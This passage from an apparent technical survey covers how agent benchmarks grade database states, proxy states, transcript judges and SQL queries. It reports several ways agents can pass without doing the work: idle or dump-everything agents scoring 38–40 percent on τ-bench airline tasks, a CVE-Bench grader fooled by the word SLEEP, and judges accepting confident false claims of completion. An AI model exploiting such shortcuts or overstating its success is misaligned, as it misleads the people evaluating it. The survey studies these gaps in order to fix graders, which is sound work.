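In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) provide a checklist for benchmark developers. Three of its items concern graders that compare states:

- The target should include every state that a successful agent could reach.
- The check should cover both the parts of the state that are relevant to the task and the parts that are not, so that it can detect unwanted changes.
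- The target should be complex enough that a random or trivial change is unlikely to reach it.

τ-bench's whole-database comparison meets the requirement to cover irrelevant parts of the state. It includes every successful outcome only if a task has just one, which was not true of the second-cheapest flights. It fails the complexity requirement on tasks where the agent should refuse, because an agent that does nothing also passes.

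Zhu and colleagues also applied the checklist to CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit weaknesses in web applications. In one kind of attack, the agent inserts a SLEEP command into a database query and learns about the data from how long the reply takes. The grader checked only whether the word SLEEP appeared in the database log. Agents could therefore pass by putting the word anywhere in a query, even if the command never ran, which inflated the measured performance by 32.5 percent.

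### An audit procedure

A builder can check most targets with five steps. The checklist recommends several of them, and the τ-bench record indicates what each can find.

1. Run the reference solution through the ordinary grader.
2. Run an agent that does nothing.
3. Inspect every task that all models fail.
4. Look for other valid outcomes.
5. Give each correction a version number and a written reason.

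Running the reference solution can reveal calls that return errors, required facts that never appear in the conversation, and requests that nobody can carry out, but it cannot show that the solution is right. When the reference is run in τ-bench, the same calls produce both the target state and the state being graded, so a wrong reference still passes. τ²-bench's automatic check against separate assertions is stronger, but only if those assertions correctly describe what the user wanted. A better test is to have a second person solve the task from the instruction, the policy and the initial database, without seeing the first solution. If the two final databases differ, either one person has made a mistake or the task has more than one right outcome.

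An agent that does nothing should pass only the tasks whose correct final database is the same as the initial one. For each task it passes, a reviewer should check that the task asks only for information or calls for a refusal. Three airline tasks in *SABER*'s list had no reference actions, so an agent that did nothing would have passed the database check on all three, although the corrected versions require a cancellation, a change of flights and a new booking.

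A task that every model fails is a good place to look for a mistake, though it may simply be hard. HAL's older page *TAU-bench Airline* includes a heatmap of success by task and agent, which makes such tasks easy to find. In one task from Terminal-Bench (2026), a set of command-line tasks graded by test programs, the instructions asked for PostgreSQL, but the tests expected the output of Spark SQL, a different database language. After the maintainers changed 28 tasks in version 2.1, no task remained unsolved. Reviewers should also read a sample of passed runs, because checking only the tasks that every model fails would miss targets that let wrong runs pass. Zhu and colleagues add that agents that succeed only on the hard tasks may be using a shortcut.

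To look for other valid outcomes, a reviewer can group the failed runs by their final databases. This can reduce hundreds of runs to a few databases that a person can read, and normalized hashes make the grouping almost no extra work. A state that agents from several developers repeatedly reach deserves attention first, though their agreement doesn't prove it is valid, since they may share a misunderstanding.

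When a reviewer accepts a correction, the task's record should contain the old target, the new one and the reason for the change. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench keep a changelog for each task, and in version 4.0 they fixed 19 tasks and removed eight. If only the target has changed, an evaluator can regrade saved final states without running the agents again. A change to the instruction, the policy or the tools requires new runs, because the agent might have acted differently. Evaluators should report the task version with every score.

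### Testing a checker on states that agents produced

A target written as a program can have gaps that its author does not notice. Li, Yuksel and colleagues (2026) measured this in *VeriEvolve* by having a language model write checking programs, or evaluators, and comparing them with human-written ones. The tasks came from MCPMark, a benchmark whose human experts spent several hours on each task and its verifier. The language model saw the instruction and the initial state but not the expert's verifier. It first described example states, some correct, some plainly wrong and some nearly right, and then wrote an evaluator that had to tell the correct states from the others.

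For 30 tasks on a file system, the model produced 141 example states. Its evaluators agreed with the expert verifiers on all of them. Li, Yuksel and colleagues then ran the same evaluators on 122 distinct final states that agents had produced while working on the tasks:

| | Expert verifier passes | Expert verifier fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Model-written evaluator passes** | 41 | 3 |
| **Model-written evaluator fails** | 6 | 72 |

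The evaluators agreed with the expert verifiers on 113 of the 122 states, or 92.6 percent. If the expert verifiers are right, the other nine were three false passes and six false fails. The evaluators' perfect result on the example states was misleading because the same model had written both the examples and the evaluators. A requirement missing from an evaluator was probably missing from the examples too. The 122 states are also not a random sample, because the experiment kept only the state that the evaluator ranked highest in each round.

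On PostgreSQL databases, the model produced evaluators for 18 of 21 tasks. For the other three, the evaluator's interface for reading the database did not adequately represent the conditions for success. The 18 evaluators agreed with the expert verifiers on 115 of 120 example states.

One false pass came from a task in which the agent had to copy a directory structure and put a placeholder file in each empty leaf directory. The evaluator checked only five of the eight such directories, so an agent that omitted the other three passed. To repair the evaluator, the system compared that agent's files with those of a stronger agent whose result the expert verifier had accepted. It turned the differences into new test cases, and the model added the missing paths in three lines of code. The new version had to give the same verdicts on all the earlier test cases. The same method repaired the evaluators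 behind the other two false passes.

The repairs still depended on the expert verifiers, which had identified the three false passes and confirmed that the stronger agent's results were correct. Li, Yuksel and colleagues also considered a way to find errors without the verifiers, which was to flag every state from the weaker agent that the evaluator accepted but that differed from the stronger agent's accepted state. This would have caught all three false passes, along with ten of the 18 correct states. That is too imprecise for automatic repair, because most of the flagged states were other valid solutions. It is more useful for a human auditor, who could have found every false pass by reading 13 of the 21 accepted states, and could have used the ten correct ones as examples of valid outcomes to test the evaluator against.

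## Letting a model predict the state or the verdict

The checks described so far need a working database that executes the agent's calls. Builders who don't have one can use a language model to read the trace and infer what the database would contain, then compare this proxy state with the target. Alternatively, the model can read the conversation and decide directly whether the agent succeeded.

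### What a real backend costs

A backend is the database together with the code of the tools that read and change it. *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward* (Chuang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2026) uses AppWorld to show how much work a backend can take to build. AppWorld's developers reported about 60,000 lines of code for the engine, 40,000 for the benchmark and 1,800 unit tests, written over 14 months. Chuang and colleagues work at PayPal, where some tools are still under development, so there may be nothing to execute yet.

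Researchers who train agents have similar complaints. *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (Li, Inan and colleagues, 2025) calls purpose-built environments heavy and brittle. *GTM* (2025) points out that real outside services respond slowly and may charge for each call, which adds up over millions of calls. *CM2* (2026) describes simulation by language models as the dominant way to avoid these problems.

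However, a simple backend is now cheap to build. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent World Model*, had GPT-5 write 1,000 environments, each with an SQLite database and, on average, 35 tools and about 2,000 lines of code. This cost about $57 per 100 environments. The code still needs checking. Two model reviewers examined a sample of 100 environments and found bugs in 74 and 83 percent of them, though the bugs blocked only 14.0 and 11.5 percent of the tasks, respectively. A generated backend is also only a plausible one, so a payment company that wants it to follow its own refund rules still has to specify them. The case for doing without a database is therefore strongest when the real system is complicated or unfinished.

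### How PayPal's proxy state works

In the method that Chuang and colleagues call Proxy State-Based Evaluation, language models play the customer, the tools, the database and the grader. Suppose a customer has a balance of $450 and wants to add $100 from a linked bank account:

1. An author writes a scenario. It contains the customer's goal, the facts the customer knows, the system facts (a balance of $450 and a valid bank account), the expected final state (a balance of $550) and the expected behaviour of the agent.
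2. The user simulator makes the request.
3. The agent calls a tool in plain language, for example "Add $100 to the balance from the linked bank account."
4. The tool simulator reads the system facts, the current proxy state and the agent's request, and writes a structured reply, such as a success message. Its instructions forbid it to invent information.
5. The state tracker reads the whole trace so far and writes out a new proxy state. A write call changes the proxy state only if the tool's reply reports success, so the balance becomes $550.
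6. The conversation continues until the customer is satisfied or ten turns have passed.
7. A judge compares the final proxy state and the conversation with what the scenario expects. It decides whether the agent completed the goal and, if not, whether the user or the agent was at fault.

Another judge looks for hallucinations, meaning information that the tool simulator or the user simulator made up.

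A real backend computes each state from the previous one by running code, sₖ = T(sₖ₋₁, aₖ). The tracker instead uses a language model f to estimate the state from the trace τₖ up to the k-th call, ŝₖ = f(τₖ).

As with a real database, the agent can reach the $550 in any way, but someone still has to write the expected state for each scenario.

The method cannot reveal a partial success the way a query to a real database can, because the tracker has only the tool's reply and no rows to query. A proxy state therefore summarizes the trace in database form and adds no new evidence.

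### How well the parts work

The benchmark has 208 scenarios, 157 for training agents and 51 for testing them. Chuang and colleagues ran each test scenario ten times. By default, the same OpenAI model simulates the customer and the tools, tracks the state and judges the result.

The tool simulator hallucinated in 1.33 percent of runs and the user simulator in 0.67 percent. When Chuang and colleagues replaced the tracker with the weaker GPT-4o, tool hallucinations rose to 3.61 percent, because the simulated tools read the proxy state before they reply. Removing facts from the scenarios also led to more hallucinations, so the low rates depend on carefully written scenarios.

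To test the tracker, three annotators examined 50 proxy states, each taken immediately after a tool call. A majority judged 46 of them (92 percent) correct. With a sample this small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 81 to 97 percent. Chuang and colleagues don't report how many of the 50 calls were writes, and the tracker has nothing to update after a read call.

The reported agreement between people and the judges is more than 90 percent. Two experts and the judge all gave the same verdict on goal completion in 82.7 percent of conversations, and on each of the two kinds of hallucination in 94.7 percent. These three figures average 90.7 percent, which may be the source of the headline number. The 82.7 percent figure doesn't fit the stated sample of 50 conversations, since 41 conversations would be 82 percent and 42 would be 84 percent. It may also understate how good the judge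 is, because requiring all three to agree is stricter than comparing the judge with one expert. It is still the most relevant figure, because the benchmark scores goal completion.

The 94.7 percent is less impressive than it looks, because if hallucinations occur in about one run in a hundred, a judge that never reports any will agree with people almost every time. *AgentLTL* (2026) compared a language-model judge with a program, both assessing whether agents' answers were grounded in their tool results. They agreed on 77.6 percent of 1,917 traces, but most of that agreement could be due to chance. The judge accepted 6.4 percent of the answers and the program 20.9 percent, and two graders accepting answers at random at those rates would agree 75.4 percent of the time (0.064 × 0.209 + 0.936 × 0.791). Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is therefore only (0.776 − 0.754) /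 (1 − 0.754) = 0.09, where 1 is perfect agreement.

Chuang and colleagues also changed which models ran the simulation and the judging. The table gives the percentage of goals that each agent completed:

| Agent | Original setup | GPT-5 simulates, Gemini 2.5 Pro judges | Gemini 2.5 Pro does both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high reasoning effort) | 85.76 | 75.78 | 86.59 |
| Qwen3-30B, fine-tuned | 77.34 | 71.89 | 79.96 |
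| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.08 | 65.79 | 70.56 |
| Qwen3-235B | 71.74 | 62.22 | 68.61 |
| Qwen3-30B | 65.64 | 53.75 | 64.59 |

All five agents keep the same order in all three setups, which is good evidence that the method can rank agents. Gemini also did not favour itself, since GPT-5's lead over it was largest when Gemini did everything. The scores are much less stable than the ranking. GPT-5's score fell ten points in the middle setup, about as much as its original lead over Gemini. The fine-tuned Qwen model beat Gemini by 1.3 points in the original setup and by 9.4 in the last. A score of 80 percent therefore means little unless the reader knows which models produced it, and two scores are comparable only if the same models produced both.

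Chuang and colleagues do not compare any proxy state with a database that executed the same calls. The three setups could agree on a ranking and still miss the same errors.

### Errors over several calls

The tracker's errors are probably not independent. If they were, an error rate of 8 percent per transition would give it a 0.92⁵, or about 66 percent, chance of getting five transitions in a row right, and a 43 percent chance of getting ten right. That would be a serious problem for long tasks.

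Chuang and colleagues designed the tracker to re-read the whole trace after every call, instead of updating its previous answer, so that errors wouldn't accumulate. If it omits a transfer after the second call but includes it after the fifth, the final proxy state is correct and the verdict is unaffected. The 66 percent is then too low, because a correct verdict doesn't require all five states to be right.

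Re-reading can also repeat an error, because the tracker may misread an ambiguous tool reply the same way each time. The errors then cluster in a few conversations. With an 8 percent error rate at each of five calls, the chance that all five states are right is between 60 percent, if no two errors occur in the same conversation, and 92 percent, if they always occur together.

Some errors become part of the trace. Suppose the tracker records the new balance as $650 instead of $550, and the customer then asks for the balance. The tool simulator reads the proxy state and answers "$650", where a real database would have returned $550. When the tracker next reads the trace, it includes a tool result that supports the wrong figure. Multiplying the accuracy of single steps therefore cannot show how reliable the final state is. A builder has to check final proxy states directly, especially after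 long conversations.

### Predicted states compared with executed ones

In *EnvSimBench*, Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026) compared models' predictions with executed states, a check missing from PayPal's evaluation, though they set a harder task. They gave seven models a complete state, one tool call and the tool's code, and asked them to predict the tool's reply and every change to the state. They then ran the code to get the correct answers. The benchmark has 400 calls from 167 simulated environments.

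When the call changed nothing, the models predicted the state correctly 99 to 100 percent of the time. When the call changed something, they got the whole state right only 10 to 23 percent of the time, or 19 to 25 percent with reasoning on. Accuracy ranged from 36 to 72 percent across the models when the call made one change, and was at most 4 percent when it made five.

Part of the difficulty comes from exact matching. One call checks a one-time password and changes five fields, including a timestamp. Qwen3.5 identified all five but predicted a time 34 seconds off, so its answer counted as wrong. A grader that ignored timestamps would have accepted it. Timestamps and other generated values appear in 23 to 28 percent of the failures on calls with three or more changes. Even if those failures counted as correct, the six models with published figures would still be wrong on 58 to 70 percent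 of these calls.

Many of the other errors would matter to any grader. In one case, a call added three valid wildlife observations, and the code contained no rule that would reject them. Three models wrongly rejected the call for having invalid latitudes, such as 38.75, and a fourth for containing duplicates made within a minute, although the observations were more than 11 days apart. In another case, DeepSeek-V3.2 refused to mark a task as completed because it supposedly already was, although the state the model had been given listed the task as "in progress".

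When a model gets the state wrong, its reply is often still correct, so an agent or a person reading the trace would notice nothing unusual. On calls with three or more changes, four of the seven models gave exactly the right reply in 50 to 64 percent of the cases where they got the state wrong.

These results are compatible with the 92 percent for PayPal's tracker. The tracker receives the tool's reply before it writes the state, it has no code to follow, and people judged its answers by their meaning. The models in *EnvSimBench* had to simulate the software, and reproducing every row that a call affects is much harder than inferring one balance from a clear reply.

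The difference matters most for collateral changes, which are often extra records such as duplicate payment requests. When a call with three or more changes should have created a new record and the model predicted the wrong state, the prediction left out the new record in 68 to 79 percent of cases. A predicted state is therefore a poor basis for checking that the agent changed nothing else.

### Judges that read only the transcript

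A judge that reads the conversation and the tool calls needs neither a database nor a target, so companies can use one on live traffic. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, tested how well such a judge replaces a database check. Im collected 2,160 runs from two agents on τ²-bench's airline and retail tasks and had GPT-4.1 mini judge each transcript twice. The judge gave the same verdict both times in 98.2 percent of runs, but it agreed with the benchmark's scoring, which compares databases, in only 56.2 percent. Of the 1,007 runs that the benchmark failed, the judge passed 929.

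To find out which was right, Im and a colleague labelled 120 runs without seeing any grader's verdict. The table shows how often each grader agreed with them on whether the agent had handled the task correctly, weighted to represent all 2,160 runs:

| Grader | Agreement | False passes | False fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark's database scoring | 81.8% | 7.0% | 11.2% |
| Rule: did a write occur when the task expected one, and only then? | 76.6% | 21.6% | 1.9% |
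| Judge with the company's policy | 62.2% | 37.8% | 0.0% |
| Judge without the policy | 58.4% | 39.9% | 1.8% |
| Passing every run | 56.8% | 43.2% | 0.0% |

The judge did barely better than a grader that passes everything. The database scoring made many errors, most of them false fails. But a one-line rule that ignores what the agent wrote to the database matched the human labels more closely than the judge did.

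In 11 of the sampled runs, the agent made a write that the policy forbade, such as cancelling a reservation against the airline's rules. The judge, GPT-4.1 mini, passed all 11, while the database scoring and the simple rule caught all 11. Because GPT-4.1 mini is a small model, Im also tried stronger ones. The strongest, GPT-5.6 Sol, still passed six of the 11. When Im gave it the policy, it caught all 11 but also failed most of the runs that people had considered correct.

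*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) suggests that such leniency arises because judges tend to treat a confident closing message as evidence of completion. Advani tested whether judges could tell false claims of success from true ones in 9,876 τ²-bench runs from eight model families. The measure was AUROC, the chance that a judge finds a random false claim more suspicious than a random true one, so guessing would score 0.5. Across five judges and five ways of prompting them, the best score was 0.64, which came from removing the closing message. Giving the judges the full task specification didn't help.

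Evidence on whether it helps to tell the judge to check every step is mixed. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) inserted single faults into correct runs of a simulated support desk and kept the cases where the final reply stayed the same. A judge given only the request and the reply could not distinguish these from the clean runs. When the same model was given each step and told to check it, it flagged every such fault and none of 100 clean runs. In Advani's experiment, the best judge scored only 0.59 with similar instructions. One likely reason for the difference is that a fault inserted into a scripted run stands out more than the mistakes agents make in real conversations.

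Judges do better in some settings, and programmed checks can be bad too. *OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared both with human verdicts on 120 runs of desktop tasks. Programs that inspected the final state agreed with people on 113 runs, and a judge that could look through the screenshots agreed on 95. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) found a trade-off on 1,302 runs of web tasks labeled by experts. When the benchmarks' own rules passed a run, the experts agreed 83.8 percent of the time, while no judge exceeded 70 percent. But the rules recognized only 55.9 percent of the successful runs, and a GPT-4o judge recognized 83.1 percent. The judges in that study are old by now, but the rules have the familiar weakness that their targets leave out valid outcomes.

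A judge can help find those omissions. Wei and colleagues ran their programs and a model judge on 450 easy tasks and investigated the 159 where they disagreed. The program was wrong in 76 of these, and an automatic procedure repaired 68 of those programs. Agreement between the programs and people rose from 85.2 to 94.1 percent.

### When a predicted state is good enough

A proxy state is a reasonable choice early in a product's design, when the tools exist only as descriptions. The team can find out whether its agent asks for the right information and chooses sensible calls, and a wrong verdict does little harm at that stage. The team can also rank agents whose scores are far apart, if the same models simulate and judge every run. PayPal's results support this use, although they come from five agents and 51 test scenarios.

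Using a judge to filter training data is harder to assess. Chuang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-30B on GPT-5 runs that their judge had passed, and the model's score on new scenarios rose from 65.64 to 77.34 percent. The gain persisted when Gemini was the judge, but all the tests used simulated environments. *Democratizing Tool Learning* (2026) reports that agents trained in environments simulated entirely by a small model can outperform agents trained on realistic data or in environments with programmed checks.

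Wang and colleagues found the opposite. On τ²-bench, agents trained in their executable environments beat agents trained with GPT-5 simulating the tools, at all three model sizes they tried. They also varied how the training runs were graded. The figures are success rates on the first attempt:

| Qwen3 model | Before training | Judge reads the trace | Program checks the state | Judge reads the trace and the state check |
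|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 15.8% | 15.7% | 14.9% | 22.6% |
| 8B | 26.4% | 26.4% | 29.6% | 33.5% |
| 14B | 36.7% | 31.0% | 29.5% | 39.0% |

Training on the judge's verdicts alone did not improve results on this benchmark. The programmed checks alone were not reliably better, which Wang and colleagues attribute to faults in the generated environments. Giving the judge the results of the state check worked best at every size. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) likewise gives its judges the actual changes to the database. A team with an executable database should show its judge the state diff. A team without one can still filter training runs by proxy state, but people should check a sample of the runs that passed, because false passes teach the agent to repeat its mistakes.

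A predicted state is not good enough for deciding whether an agent is safe to release, reporting an absolute success rate, or separating two agents a few points apart. It also can't test the tools or reliably show that an agent left other records alone. For these purposes, a team can start with a small real database that covers its riskiest write calls, such as refunds and cancellations. The team can then run the proxy method on the same tasks to see how often, and in which direction, its verdicts differ from those based on the real database's final state.

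## Which tasks the method suits and which it misjudges

Building a real database for a grader is only worthwhile if correct and incorrect runs leave it in different states. If a correct run and an incorrect run can end in the same state, a grader that checks only the final state must pass both or fail both. If correct runs can end in several states, a grader that accepts only one of them will also fail every correct run that ends in another.

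For a refund, R contains one state, and an agent that refunds the wrong amount or the wrong card fails because it leaves the database in a different state. For a question about a baggage allowance, R contains only the initial state, so an agent that gives the wrong allowance can still pass, since answering doesn't change the database.

| Task type | Verdict of a state check | Typical error | Extra check needed |
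|---|---|---|---|
| Booking, refund or record update | Reliable if the target is right | Passes an agent that skipped a required confirmation | The trace, for required steps |
| Multi-step workflow with one permitted outcome | Reliable, often even for the order of steps | Misses the order of steps that don't affect each other | The trace, if the policy fixes that order |
| Question that only needs reading | Passes every agent that writes nothing | False pass | The answer itself, or the query run on several databases |
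| Request the agent should refuse | Passes an agent that does nothing | False pass | A required action or record, or a judged question about the reply |
| Several equally good outcomes | Passes only the outcomes in the target | False fail | A condition that accepts all of them |
| Free text, such as an email | Fails a good text with different wording | False fail | Exact checks on the other fields and a judged question about the text |
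| Advice to the user | Passes good and bad advice alike | False pass | A judged question with the right advice written into it |
| Program that must keep working as new data arrive | Tests one delivery of the data | False pass | The same data, delivered late, twice or out of order |

Many tasks belong in more than one row. Mei Davis wanted a return, which changes the database, and also two figures, which an agent can report without changing it. A builder should therefore sort each requirement of a task separately and choose a check for it.

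### Tasks that leave a distinctive mark

Bookings, refunds and record updates suit the method because the customer wants specific changes to the database. Longer workflows also suit it if the policy permits only one outcome. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) extends τ-bench with 97 customer-service tasks at a fictional bank, each with a target database state. The tasks take 9.5 tool calls on average and 33 at most.

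The bank's products, policies and procedures are spread over 698 documents. The agent starts with 14 tools and can use each of another 51 only after finding its name and arguments in a document. Graders normally have to read the trace to tell whether an agent looked something up. In these tasks, an agent that never finds the right document can't make the required write, so the failed search also shows in the final state.

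Taking steps in the wrong order can also change the final database state. In one task, the customer wants to dispute a transaction and raise her credit limit, but the bank automatically rejects requests for a higher limit while a dispute is pending. If the agent files the dispute and immediately requests the increase, the bank rejects the request and her limit stays the same.

This works because the two writes interfere with each other. Two writes a and b commute in a state s if both orders lead to the same result:

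T(T(s, a), b) = T(T(s, b), a).

A state check detects the order of two steps only when the order changes the final state. In the earlier bank example, it can detect the order of the dispute and the credit request, but it accepts the bill payment and the transfer in either order because the final balances are the same. That is usually what a builder wants, but the check misses violations of a rule such as "verify the customer's identity before looking up the account", because the lookup doesn't change the database.

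Other mistakes in the banking tasks leave an extra or incorrect write in the database. In one task, the agent files a dispute and learns that the bank is still reviewing it. The customer then says the bank has approved all her disputes and asks for the money. Many agents credit her account without checking. In another task, a customer who has lost a wallet asks the agent to freeze a card, but the rules for that card require cancelling it. Shi and colleagues had language models explain the failed runs and group the explanations. About 5 percent of the failures came from ignoring the necessary order of steps and about 4 percent from believing the customer, though these figures depend on how accurate the models' explanations are.

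Such long tasks need planning to keep a single right outcome. Shi and colleagues give the simulated customer conditional rules for the important moments. For example, if the agent freezes all three of a customer's debit cards, the customer says one has turned up in a jacket pocket. Two reviewers who had not written the tasks then checked every target state and worked through at least one valid solution to each task by hand.

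Shi and colleagues also ran agents without access to the documents. These agents passed only about 2 percent of the 97 tasks, because two tasks test whether the agent makes something up when the information doesn't exist. An agent therefore earns almost all of its score by finding and applying the bank's rules.

### Agents that do nothing and agents that output everything

In τ-bench's original airline tasks, an agent can earn far more without doing the work. Zhu and colleagues, who wrote the checklist for benchmark developers described earlier, tested two trivial agents:

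| Agent | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| Returns immediately without doing anything | 38% | 6% |
| Outputs all the data | 40% | 9.6% |

At the time, an agent based on GPT-4o scored about 35 percent on the airline tasks, less than either of them.

An agent that does nothing passes 19 of the 50 airline tasks. In these tasks, the customer wants something the policy forbids, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, so the target database state is the initial state. The tasks also list no facts that the agent must tell the customer. The agent should look up the ticket, see that it is non-refundable and explain why it can't help, but τ-bench gives the same score to an agent that never replies. Up to three of the 19 may be tasks whose missing reference actions *SABER* corrected.

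The agent that outputs everything makes no writes either, so it passes the same tasks. It also passes one more airline task and about four more retail tasks, where the required fact is a short string such as "4" that a copy of the whole database is bound to contain. A real agent can't read the whole database, but it could paste the result of every tool call into its reply.

Repeating the tasks doesn't expose these agents, because they do the same thing every time. Their chance of passing all k attempts is 38 or 40 percent for any k, while a real agent's chance normally falls as k grows.

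The 38 percent is better read as the most an agent could gain by doing nothing, because an agent that refuses properly earns the same points honestly. Zhu and colleagues describe it as an overestimate of performance. The refusal tasks do measure restraint. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), the paper behind HAL, reports scores below 38 percent in at least seven of 14 airline evaluations. GPT-5 scored 30 percent at medium reasoning effort, and DeepSeek R1 scored 10 percent. R1 therefore failed at least 14 of the 19 tasks that an idle agent passes, so it must have made writes that it shouldn't have, unless technical faults spoiled some of its runs.

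Those scores are now history. On 20 November 2026, OpenRouter listed GPT-5.1 as the leader on τ²-bench's airline tasks, with 80.0 percent. Current agents are well above the idle agent, but the tasks that it passes still affect how to read their scores. Suppose an idle agent passes a fraction f of the tasks, and a real agent passes all of those and scores S overall. Its success rate on the remaining tasks is then

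(S − f) / (1 − f).

With S = 0.80 and f = 0.38, this is 0.68. An evaluator can avoid the guesswork by reporting refusal tasks separately.

### Later versions of τ-bench

EvalScope's page on τ²-bench includes a typical refusal task. A customer, Emma Kim, wants to cancel a reservation that the policy doesn't allow her to cancel, and says someone told her she didn't need insurance. The task has no reference actions or required facts, but it does have a natural-language assertion that the agent should refuse. An agent that did nothing would fail the task if this assertion counted towards the score.

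*When Should an Agent Refresh?* (2026) lists what counts in two releases of the benchmark. The later one is τ³-bench, which contains the official task fixes:

| Domain | Version 0.2.0 (October 2025) | Version 1.0.0 (March 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Airline, 50 tasks | Database and required facts | Unchanged |
| Retail, 114 tasks | Database and required facts | Database and judged assertions for 112 tasks, database alone for two |
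| Telecom, 114 tasks | Assertions on the final state, plus required actions in 20 tasks | Unchanged |

The airline tasks still have this gap. The assertion about Emma Kim doesn't affect the score in either version, so an agent that ignores her still passes. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which reuses the airline tasks, has a language model judge whether the agent followed the policy, but excludes that judgement from its scores to keep them comparable with the original. The task fixes may have changed how many airline tasks an agent passes by doing nothing. Anyone with the task file can check by counting the tasks that have no required facts and no writes among their reference actions.

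The retail tasks are partly fixed. Only 40 of them have assertions for a model to judge, so the database alone decides the other 74. An agent that does nothing still passes any of those 74 whose target is the initial state. The retail score no longer checks for required strings, so an agent can't raise its score by outputting all the data to match them.

An agent cannot pass the telecom tasks by doing nothing. A fixable fault leaves at least one assertion false until someone repairs it. The agent cannot fix some faults, such as a SIM card locked with a PIN. In those tasks, it must transfer the customer to a human, according to the *Banking Data And Task Explorer*, an unofficial guide to the benchmark's data and code.

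The simplest way to fix refusal tasks elsewhere is to require a visible action. The task could require the agent to transfer the customer, or to close the support ticket with a code for the reason it refused. If a refusal appears only in the conversation, a language model can judge the reply, but the builder should test that judge on an empty reply. Zhu and colleagues found that the judge in WebArena, a benchmark of web tasks, accepted an empty reply as correct when a task had no valid answer.

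A builder can also pair each refusal task with an almost identical one in which the policy allows the request, and give credit only when the agent gets both right. An agent that does nothing, agrees to everything, or transfers everyone then scores zero on the pairs.

### Questions that only need reading

When a customer or analyst only wants information, the grader has to examine the answer. For *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* (2026), Ma, Shankar and colleagues wrote a separate checking script for each of 104 questions about 17 datasets. If the answer is a number, the script accepts any value within a set tolerance. If it is a list of titles, every title must appear in the reply. If it is a list of books with their ratings, each rating must also appear close to the right book. τ-bench's substring check doesn't check whether a figure is near the right item, so an agent could swap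 Mei Davis's two figures and still pass.

These scripts accept a reply that contains the right answer even if it also contains wrong ones. One benchmark question is which Asian stock index has had the highest average intraday volatility since 2020. An agent that named every Asian index would pass. Ma and colleagues accept this weakness because finding the extra errors would take human reviewers or a model judge. A builder could instead make the agent submit its final answer in a separate field that allows only one name.

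Often the agent's product is a database query that someone will run again. Graders usually score it by execution accuracy, as *Seq2SQL* did. Two queries are equivalent only if they return the same result on every valid database, as *Fundamental Challenges in Evaluating Text2SQL Solutions and Detecting Their Limitations* (2025) points out:

Q ≡ Q* if and only if Q(D) = Q*(D) for every valid database D.

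The usual test runs a query on only one database, so a wrong query can pass by coincidence. *Taming SQL Complexity* (2025) gives the example of a query that should list employees who earn more than $50,000 but leaves out the salary condition. If everyone in the test database earns more than that, the query still returns the right rows. Coincidences are especially likely when the right answer is an empty table, because many wrong queries also return nothing.

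A query can also calculate the wrong thing and still produce the right ranking. Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Queries to Insights*, describe a request for the counties with the greatest crash burden, weighted by severity. In their scoring, a fatal crash counts as 5 and a crash without injuries as 1. A query that ignores the weights and just counts crashes runs without an error. Suppose there are only two counties:

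| Snapshot | County | Crashes | Number of crashes | Severity score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | North | 1 fatal, 3 without injuries | 4 | 8 |
| 1 | South | 2 without injuries | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | North | 4 without injuries | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | South | 2 fatal | 2 | 10 |

On snapshot 1, both queries rank North first, so the wrong one passes. On snapshot 2, the right query ranks South first and the wrong one still ranks North first.

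The remedy is to run both queries on several databases and require the same result each time. *Fundamental Challenges in Evaluating Text2SQL Solutions and Detecting Their Limitations* describes test suites that add at least four variants of each database. The variants must include rows that would expose likely mistakes, such as an employee who earns $40,000. *SynSQL* (2026) generates extra databases automatically. Requiring queries to be right on all of them lowered accuracy on BIRD, a widely used set of query-writing tasks, by 6 to 9 percent relative to the official score. The ranking of systems stayed much the same, but the gaps between them changed, so relying on one database matters most when two systems have similar scores.

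Showing a model judge the results does not replace testing on more databases. In an experiment from *The Stochastic Shift* (2026), a judge that also saw the results accepted a query that removed duplicate rows when it should have kept them. The correct query happened to return the same rows on that database.

*SpotIt* (2025) uses formal verification to check whether two queries are equivalent, which also finds mistakes in the reference query. In one BIRD task, the reference had a badly written condition in which the database treated the text "+-" as false. Comparing rows would never have revealed this, because the generated query and the reference both returned the date 1989-08-28.

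Comparing rows can also mark a correct query wrong. In their checklist, Zhu and colleagues give the example of a BIRD question about the country with the smallest population. If several countries tie, one correct query returns all of them and another returns only one, and either is a reasonable answer. The task writer can add a sentence about ties to the question or accept both results.

An agent can also reach the target state by coincidence on tasks that change the database. Suppose a user asks an agent to cancel every open order over $100, and all the open orders in the test database cost more than that. An agent that ignores the limit and cancels everything reaches the target state. If the database also had an open order for $95, that agent would cancel it too and fail the task. For each condition in a request, the initial state should contain at least one row that meets all the other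 conditions but not that one.

### Programs that have to work again tomorrow

Some users want an agent to write a program that will keep changing a database after the agent has finished, such as a script that adds each day's sales to a revenue table. Running the script once and checking the table tests only one delivery of the data, but in practice records can arrive late, twice or in the wrong order. *ArrivalBench* (Kothari, 2026) looked at seven benchmarks in which agents write such programs, and all seven run them once on fixed data.

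Kothari gave 40 such tasks to 11 models. Each agent knew that its script would run once for every batch of new records, on a database that keeps its contents between runs. Nobody warned it about late or repeated records. The agent had up to three attempts to pass an ordinary test on one snapshot. Kothari then ran the final script again with the same records arriving under different delivery schedules. For every schedule d, the script had to satisfy

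final state(script, d) = result computed from the complete set of records.

The right-hand side is the same for every schedule, so a script that passes under one schedule and fails under another must be mishandling the way the data arrive.

The results for six of the models show how little the snapshot test reveals. The last column is the share of scripts that left wrong data without any error under at least one schedule, among those that had passed the snapshot test and did not crash:

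| Model | Passed on one snapshot | Silently wrong on other schedules |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 7.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 16.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 99.5% | 35.2% |
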